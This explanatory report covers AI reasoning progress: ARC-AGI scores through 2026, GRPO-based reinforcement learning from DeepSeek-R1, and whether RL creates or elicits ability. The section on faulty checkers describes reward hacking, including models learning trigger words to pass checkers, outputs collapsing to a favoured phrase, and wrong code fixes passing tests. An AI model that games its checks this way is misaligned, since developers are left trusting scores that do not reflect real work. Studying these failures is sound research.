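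In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The Standard score is the one to compare with the earlier official scores. ARC Prize also found that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, presumably with the adapter, since such efficiency would be hard to reconcile with a score of 62.7 per cent.

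The Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 semi-private games, or about $475 a game. The adapter run cost about $342 a game. Human testers cost far less. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

Several newer models have scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October 2026, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and GPT-6.2 at 100.00. The list does not name the harness, but it puts GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, so these scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7.

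Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have models close to these scores. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small did slightly better on the two older tests but scored 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Both would have been among the best models on ARC-AGI-2 at the start of 2026.

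The table gives the main results. Costs for ARC-AGI-3 are averages per game.

| Date | System | Question set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ARC-AGI-1: competition programs* | | | | |
| 2020 | Competition winner | private | about 20% | not stated |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | private | 53.5% | not stated |
| Dec 2024 | Ensemble of entries | private | 81% | not stated |
| *ARC-AGI-1: language models* | | | | |
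| 2020 | GPT-3 | not stated | 0% | not stated |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | semi-private | 5% | not stated |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | semi-private | about 18% | not stated |
| Dec 2024 | o1, highest setting | semi-private | about 32% | not stated |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | semi-private | 75.7% | $26 |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | semi-private | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | semi-private | 53% | not stated |
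| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | semi-private | 98.5% | not stated |
| *ARC-AGI-2* | | | | |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | semi-private | about 3% | not stated |
| Nov 2025 | Nvidia team, competition winner | private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Dec 2025 | Poetiq | semi-private | 54% | not stated |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | semi-private | 83.3% | not stated |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | semi-private | 92.5% | not stated |
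| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | semi-private | 95.8% | not stated |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | | | | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | semi-private | 0.50% | not stated |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | 7.8% | not stated |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | 30.2% | not stated |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | semi-private | 62.7% | $475 |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | semi-private | 99.9% | $342 |
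| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2, harness not stated | semi-private | 100.00% | not stated |

### Why the gap kept reopening

It took five years for any single system to score above 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. General models took less than 16 months to pass 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months to do so on ARC-AGI-3 with the more helpful harness. In July, when the ARC-AGI-3 record was 7.8 per cent, Alberto extended the trend line and predicted that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year; models using that harness saturated it two months later.

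These three intervals are too few to give a precise rate of acceleration, and they end at different scores. Most of the first interval's five years also passed before anyone had built a reasoning model, the method that eventually worked. By the time ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 appeared, companies already had reasoning models and were improving them quickly.

When Chollet announced the o3 results, he argued that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, a high score on any one ARC test proves little. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 supports his view, because it reopened the gap. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent on the new games. Anyone who took the first score as a measure of general ability to learn unfamiliar rules would have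 been badly wrong about the second. ARC Prize expects to find more such gaps and plans to release a new version every year up to a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026).

Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI seem to be getting harder to find. One person could put together the original ARC puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a game studio, built its own game engine, tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and kept 135. Its designers often found it harder to think of new games than to build them. The standard for "easy for humans" has also become looser. Two people each solved nearly all of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A game could qualify for ARC-AGI-3 if as few as two of its ten testers finished it, and successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

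This evidence is suggestive, but some of it is irrelevant. Interactive games take more work to build than still grids, regardless of what AI can do. And a candidate game's suitability depended on how people performed on it, so we can't infer from the 279 rejected games how many tasks a designer must invent to find one that the best models fail. A better measure would be the share of new, easy-for-human tasks that those models fail. We can't get that share from a test built around known weaknesses, because its designers were looking for failures.

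The reopened gap may also be smaller than the launch scores suggest. On one of the public games, no leading model got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. At least some of the near-zero scores therefore reflected poor memory between moves, or the harsh scoring rule, rather than an inability to work out how a game functions. This makes the later rise less surprising and weakens the claim that the launch scores exposed a deep deficiency.

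I think the record supports a more limited version of Chollet's view.

As late as March 2026, designers could still build tasks that untrained people solved in minutes and the best models almost entirely failed, but they could not build ones that stayed out of the models' reach for long. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said that spring that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI. Scores improved within months. Whether this is the kind of progress he meant depends partly on how much developers had trained their models on similar games, which they could do once the format was public.

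## Training models on problems with checkable answers

The jump in mathematics scores and the first large gains on ARC both came with reasoning models, and the basic method for training these models is simple. Developers give a model many problems whose answers a program can check, let it try each one several times, and adjust it so that successful attempts become more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the name to the training recipe for a model called Tülu 3.

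The best-documented case is DeepSeek's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1, built on the same base model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). R1-Zero is more instructive because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions.

### One training step

Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 solutions to each, and a program marked all 512. For a mathematics problem, the program compared the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its working and its answer between the correct tags, but neither reward depended on whether the working made sense.

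The next task is to decide which solutions to encourage. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each solution with the others the model wrote for the same question. If solution i in a group of G earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push.

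Suppose the model writes eight solutions, two of them right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Right solutions count for more when they are rare. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are right, each gets only +0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

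An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. This prediction is hard partway through a long solution because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem, which also saves considerable memory and computing.

Two further terms in the formula limit how much the model changes. The first, clipping, compares a solution's likelihood under the updated model with its likelihood when the model wrote it. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no benefit, so a single lucky batch cannot change the model too much. DeepSeek set a loose limit for R1, letting a good solution become 11 times as likely before clipping applied. It found that tighter limits discarded too much of the training signal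 and looser ones risked making training unstable.

The other term is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities drift away from those of a reference copy. DeepSeek gave it a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift but did not keep it close to its starting point.

### What the training did to R1-Zero

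DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. R1-Zero's average single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7 per cent. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 per cent for single attempts, apparently from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.) On the MATH problems, the model's accuracy soon reached 90 to 95 per cent at the easier levels and stayed there, while at the hardest level it rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

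R1-Zero's solutions also grew much longer, eventually running to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became common only after training step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the model developed strategies such as rechecking its work without being taught them.

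That reading warrants some caution for two reasons. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, and both scores and lengths jumped, so the growth partly reflects the new limit. The base model had also read web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, and may have picked up some habits from them. To check this, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the conventionally trained version. Imitation of o1 therefore can't explain the whole effect, though this test doesn't show how much of the ability the base model already had.

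R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples, made by cleaning up R1-Zero's solutions. This intermediate model scored 59.0 per cent on the AIME. Reinforcement learning, now with an added reward for keeping to one language, raised the score to 74.0 per cent. After another round of training on examples and a final round of reinforcement learning, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. It also solved 75 per cent of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training.

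Smaller models could learn this ability efficiently by imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions it had generated during R1's development and filtered for correctness. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6 per cent on the AIME this way, while one of the same size trained with reinforcement learning reached only 47.0 per cent. The original training was also inexpensive. DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero cost $202,000 and the whole project $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour and not counting the base model.

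OpenAI has disclosed much less. When it announced o1, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to answer. It presented o3 as a scaled-up version of the same approach. It has not published the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards for either model. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the training behind the gold-medal systems of 2025 as "largely undisclosed". R1's AIME score was almost identical to the 79.2 per cent that OpenAI reported for the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek's method is therefore enough to reach o1's level on this test, but OpenAI may have used a different one.

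### Three requirements

The method needs a fast and reliable checker. Training R1-Zero required grading millions of answers, far more than human graders could have handled. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because they are hard to check, and it did not use neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit the networks' mistakes.

This training also needs many problems. DeepSeek assembled 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Some of the logic problems came from programs that can generate as many puzzles as a developer wants. ARC puzzles also suit this approach.

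The third requirement is that the model sometimes succeeds at the start of training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^16. This is 56 per cent when p is 5 per cent, 15 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and only 1.6 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent. In the last case, more than 98 per cent of groups contain only failures, and the model learns nothing from them.

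DeepSeek's first attempts at this kind of training, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. As their answers got longer, these models tended to repeat themselves. DeepSeek concluded that it needs a sufficiently large model, but the similarly small Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, which suggests that prior skill in mathematics can partly make up for a model's small size.

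Developers now choose problems with this in mind. Qu and colleagues removed problems that their model never solved or solved at least 70 per cent of the time. They chose 16 attempts per problem because that left only 2 to 3 per cent of the remaining problems unsolved. For the Nemotron system that won gold at the 2026 IMO, Nvidia kept only problems that the starting model had solved in one to three of four attempts. If a model hardly ever succeeds, developers can first train it on worked examples or give partial credit for incomplete solutions.

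### From answers to proofs

Training on final answers rewards a faulty argument as much as a sound one if the answer is right, which helps explain models' poor results on the 2025 USAMO. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) adds that models trained this way are also poor at checking proofs and often accept arguments with obvious flaws.

One solution is to have the model write its proofs in Lean. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to reward individual steps as well as complete proofs. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement captures the original problem.

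Shao and colleagues instead trained a model to grade proofs in ordinary language. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score and s′ was its own. A grader could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the faults it listed. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real, and the quality of the grader's comments, as judged by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

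The grader then supplied the rewards for training a model to write proofs. The proof's grade made up 76 per cent of the reward, and the rest depended on how accurately the model assessed its own proof, so it was rewarded for reporting errors. With an extensive search, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader's scores.

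*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* compares Nvidia's Nemotron model before and after the company trained it on 9,597 proof problems. Nvidia modelled the reward on that of Shao and colleagues but left out the part for self-assessment. Three models from other companies graded both versions on 30 development problems worth 210 points in all. The original earned 162 points (77 per cent) and the trained version 180 (86 per cent). Each version wrote, graded and revised its own proofs over up to eight rounds, so some of the gain may come from better grading or revision. The original was already a strong reasoning model, so it had less room to improve than a base model would.

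Qu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a seven-point marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, with marks for intermediate results and a list of errors that earn no points. A smaller model then graded each attempt against the scheme. Their own model has only 4 billion parameters and was first trained on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. It scored 40 per cent on a set of Olympiad-style proof problems, or 57 per cent when it could summarise and revise its work over several rounds.

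### Work without a single right answer

Marking schemes can also cover work that has no reference solution. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a standard way to turn one into a reward. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. A model judges whether each criterion holds (g_k = 1) or not (g_k = 0), and the reward is

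R = [Σ_(w_k>0) w_k g_k + Σ_(w_k<0) |w_k|(1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|

If someone asks about chest pain, the scheme might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about medication, and a weight of −2 to announcing a definite diagnosis, so that a reply earns 2 points for avoiding one. A reply that advises urgent care, doesn't ask about medication and offers no diagnosis scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An empty reply would score 0.2 because it offers no diagnosis.

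*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports that one group found combining these rewards with exact checks worked better than using either alone. The drawback is that training then depends on the quality of the judge. To reward helpfulness in R1, DeepSeek trained a scoring model on pairs of responses that another of its language models had compared. It used such rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because training on them for longer could lead R1 to exploit them. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

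For tasks that take many actions, developers build simulated environments, such as a copy of a software project where the model can read and edit files and a program tests the result at the end. DeepSeek's data included 8,000 bug-fixing tasks of roughly this kind, but the company did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each check took so long. R1 solved 49.2 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model but without reasoning training. On the AIME, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and V3 scored 39.2 per cent. DeepSeek's explanation that slow checks limited the gain on software is plausible, though the two kinds of task differ in other ways too.

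### How a faulty checker teaches the wrong thing

Even in mathematics, checkers sometimes reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. If a checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of

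J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A checker that accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones leaves 70 per cent of the signal. In one study, a model's score on a set of MATH problems rose from 5 to 72 per cent even though the researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76 per cent. Results like this support the claim in the title of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). But tolerance for wrong rewards varies between models, and another model in the same study collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong.

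Checker errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. Suppose all 16 solutions to a hard question are wrong, but the checker accepts one because it contains a certain word. That solution gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what each right answer earned in the earlier example. Training then makes the model more likely to use the word, so more wrong solutions pass and the habit is reinforced again. Because a rare success earns the largest advantage, training rewards exploiting the flaw most strongly on questions the model can't yet solve.

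Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately produced this effect with arithmetic problems. With a correct checker, the model solved 85.6 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. When the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", the score fell to 0.6 per cent. With a checker that accepted responses opening with "Certainly", the score levelled off at 64.3 per cent. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

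Such flaws also arise by accident. Another study in the survey used a language model as the judge, and it tended to approve responses with a promising opening. After training, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Simulated environments can also reward wrong answers. In a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that still passed the tests for 28.5 per cent. Even Nemotron's strict panel of graders unanimously accepted a development-set proof whose claimed answer had an explicit counterexample. If that verdict had been used as a training reward, it would have reinforced the mistake.

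Developers can't reliably spot this from the training record, because a wrong answer that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a right one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect such errors, and propose independently auditing a sample of answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment in which a deliberately weakened checker supplied the rewards for a model with 4 billion parameters, while an exact checker scored every attempt. One such weakened checker, which accepted answers too easily, lowered the true score in every repeat of the experiment, compared with training on exact rewards. An exact checker was available because the task consisted of applying rules that a program could execute. No such program exists for essays or medical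 advice, so an audit means asking people, who may disagree.

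## Whether the training created the ability or drew it out

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that a model already produces occasionally, so it may have taught the models little new mathematics and mostly made them do consistently what they could already do sometimes. Researchers have argued about this since early 2025, and the answer affects how suddenly another weak spot could close.

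Suppose a model solves a problem on 2 per cent of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 99.4 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98^256). Anyone who looks only at first attempts will conclude that the model can't solve the problem. If training then raises the success rate to 80 per cent, the improvement will look like a new ability, even though the model could already produce correct solutions.

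### Giving base models more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on six problem sets, ranging from school word problems to the AIME. The trained versions did better on first attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On the science-heavy problems that Google used to test Minerva, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures.

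In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 256 (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled the single-attempt score but hardly changed the share of problems the model could solve at all. The later decline in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, may be due more to the small training set. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt scores rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the others, which suggests the model was increasingly memorising.

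On the 2024 AIME, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved 20, of which its starting model had solved 19. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training doesn't extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. But they tested fairly small models with modest amounts of training, and left open whether much more training would change the result. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison for o1 or o3, because OpenAI hasn't published their base models.

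### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a right answer even if the reasoning is wrong, and this matters more as k grows. On an AIME question, 1,024 blind guesses include the right answer about 64 per cent of the time, and 8,192 guesses almost always do.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching correct answers by guessing. They removed 12 AIME questions that the 7-billion-parameter model could sometimes answer without any working, then read the working behind its correct answers to the seven hardest questions that remained. Excluding one ambiguous case, the model had produced at least one valid solution to five of the other six. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the model wasn't only guessing. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a wrong program rarely passes every test.

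In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the working were correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had a smaller reasoning model judge each solution several times. The trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was much less apparent on easier tests, because the base model could find valid solutions within a few attempts.

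This is good evidence that scoring only final answers overstates what base models can do on hard problems. It is weaker evidence that training created new mathematical ability, because the judge also rejected incomplete working, so a model could score better just by learning to write out every step. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) checked answers by hand and found that valid reasoning supported most of the correct ones, particularly at larger values of k. Guessing probably inflates scores more for some models and tests than for others.

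### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply to Yue and colleagues was that the experiments had stopped too soon. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia introduced ProRL, a method for training a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They argued that earlier work had often stayed within one field, such as mathematics, and ended before the model had explored much. They also reported new patterns of reasoning after training, but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

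*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examined the ProRL models question by question, mostly with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. Four of its eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to play down its gains. The second version of the model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, only 9 of them in mathematics. It failed every attempt at 175 questions that the starting model had solved at least once. Both models solved another 2,388.

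The gains in reliability were much larger. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the first version's single-attempt score from 12 to 96 per cent, but the starting model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, including a one-dimensional relative of the ARC puzzles, the trained model still scored higher than the starting model at the largest number of attempts. So training can help a model find solutions that the starting model almost never finds, but it rarely did so in these experiments.

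Two details complicate the comparison. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, so it was not strictly a base model. Wu and colleagues also allowed up to 8,192 attempts at AIME questions, and guessing makes those results hard to interpret.

By 2026 some researchers were trying to explain how training might get past the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, by building up to problems the model never solves at first, can help it learn from them.

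*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model combine them into reasoning it previously lacked. This could work because improvements on each step compound. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the whole problem about 35 per cent of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since the model could already do each step some of the time but could hardly ever do all ten together.

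### Small sets of worked solutions

If most of the ability is already there, a little teaching should bring it out. *LIMO* (2025) reports that a model trained on 817 worked solutions scored 57.1 per cent on the AIME and 94.8 per cent on MATH. Earlier models of this kind had used 100 times as much training data. The LIMO model achieved most of the AIME score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter imitation model with about a thousandth as many examples, although the two setups differed.

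*s1* (2025) took a similar approach, selecting 1,000 examples from a collection of 59,000. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites the success of this small set as evidence that the ability to reason is latent in the base model.

A thousand solutions can't contain all the knowledge needed for competition mathematics, so most of it must have come from earlier training. But the examples may still have taught the model new ways to use that knowledge, such as working at length and checking intermediate results. The examples were also good ones to copy. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote the original solutions for s1, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the replacements in a later version.

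Imitating a stronger model can improve a model's abilities more than reinforcement learning from the same starting point. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. The small-data results therefore show that a prepared model can improve quickly, but not that it would have found the same methods without a stronger model to copy.

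### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Shao who worked on DeepSeekMath-V2) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with progressively less informative rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on 500 problems from MATH. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points, and even rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

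Random rewards encourage good and bad solutions equally, so on average their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement in mathematics to clipping, which limits how far each update can change the model. They calculate that clipping introduces a slight bias towards whatever the model was already likely to write. Without clipping, the improvement no longer appeared reliably.

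One of those likely habits, writing Python code as part of its working, happened to be useful in this model, even though the model couldn't run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to about 96 per cent.

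Shao and colleagues got much of the same improvement without training. When they made the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4 per cent. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim that training improves reasoning should at least show that it beats giving the starting model a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training. By that standard, some of the reported gains from reinforcement learning probably only make up for bad prompting of the starting model.

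The effect also depends heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. One explanation is that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during their earlier training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60 per cent of each problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Shao and colleagues' results on newer questions fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, but none of the substitute rewards added more than 4.5 points on the 2025 exam.

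*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoided the problem by generating new arithmetic questions. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and the model improved beyond what its base version could do. This is evidence against treating the Qwen results as typical, and evidence that accurate rewards can do more than bring out behavior the model already had, at least in arithmetic.

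But the dispute isn't over. Gupta and Joshi also cite work finding that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training with random rewards as a way to detect dormant abilities. In one experiment, it used strings of random tokens as questions, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first. This held for OLMo, Qwen and Llama models.

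### Repeated sampling as an early sign

As Wu and colleagues explain, a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no solution is entirely absent from it. For practical purposes, an ability is latent if the model succeeds often enough for training to find and reinforce the successes.

When training draws out an ability the model already has, improvement can be quick. Wen and colleagues saw better reasoning on the 2024 AIME within 20 training steps. There may also be much room for further improvement. After Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, its single-attempt score was still more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts.

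Developers can look for such an ability beforehand by running a model hundreds of times on each question. For mathematics, this would probably have given some warning. Qwen2.5-7B, released in the same month as o1-preview, solved only 10 per cent of the competition problems in Yue and colleagues' test on a single attempt, but it solved 69 per cent at least once in 256 attempts. Some of those successes were probably guesses, but the hand checks and programming results make it unlikely that most were.

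The test works best when a correct answer is very hard to guess, as with ARC grids or programs that must pass many tests. It also needs an automatic checker, because reading a thousand attempts at every question is impractical. This rules it out for many of the weak spots people might most want to know about.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. If a model fails a question n times in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3/n, which is 1.2 per cent for 256 attempts. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time could fail all 256 attempts, yet still produce enough correct solutions in training to start learning.

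If the ability really is out of the model's reach, there is no reason to expect a few hundred training steps to close the gap, and sampling the current model won't show when it will close. A better base model, a carefully ordered set of easier problems, or worked solutions from a stronger model could each still close it.

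## More computation and memory while answering

After training, developers can improve a model's answers without changing the model by using more computation on each question. They can let it write a longer chain of thought, combine many of its attempts, or have it test and revise a draft. A model that can solve a problem once in a hundred attempts is of little use unless something picks out the right attempt, and several of these methods do so without an answer key.

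The simplest method is to let the model write more. *ARC Prize 2025* compares two versions of Google's Gemini 3 on the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more compute-intensive Deep Think version used 138,000. Most of that was presumably wasted, since higher settings produce longer reasoning even when a puzzle doesn't need it. On a harder puzzle, the extra length lets a model detect that an idea fails and try another. In one excerpt, Claude Opus 4.5 detects that its draft breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and looks for a different arrangement.

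### Votes and parallel reasoning

Voting over many attempts helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and its mistakes are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers. In 25 attempts it will give the right answer about ten times and each wrong one once or twice, so the right answer wins the vote more than 95 per cent of the time.

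On the second question, every failed attempt gives the same wrong answer. The right answer wins a vote of 5 attempts only 32 per cent of the time, a vote of 25 about 15 per cent, and a vote of 101 about 2 per cent. A tempting shortcut can cause this, such as assuming that the number of regions in a circle keeps doubling.

Such shared mistakes do less harm on ARC, which allows two tries. A system can submit its two most common grids, so it can still submit the right answer when one wrong grid is more common.

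Voting also requires answers that can match, and two correct proofs of the same theorem are rarely identical. Gemini Deep Think instead combines its parallel lines of reasoning. A system that does this can, in principle, use a partial result from one attempt to repair a gap in another, which voting does not allow. But combining attempts depends on the model's ability to judge its own work, which was poor among public models in early 2025.

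### Testing and revising

A refinement loop avoids some of this dependence when the task supplies a test, as ARC does with its solved examples. A program proposes many candidate rules, applies each one to the example inputs, compares the results with the known outputs, and uses the mismatches to produce better candidates. In the invented puzzle about counting shapes, the rule "one cell for each colour" fits the first example but gives two cells instead of three on the second, so the loop can reject it before submitting an answer.

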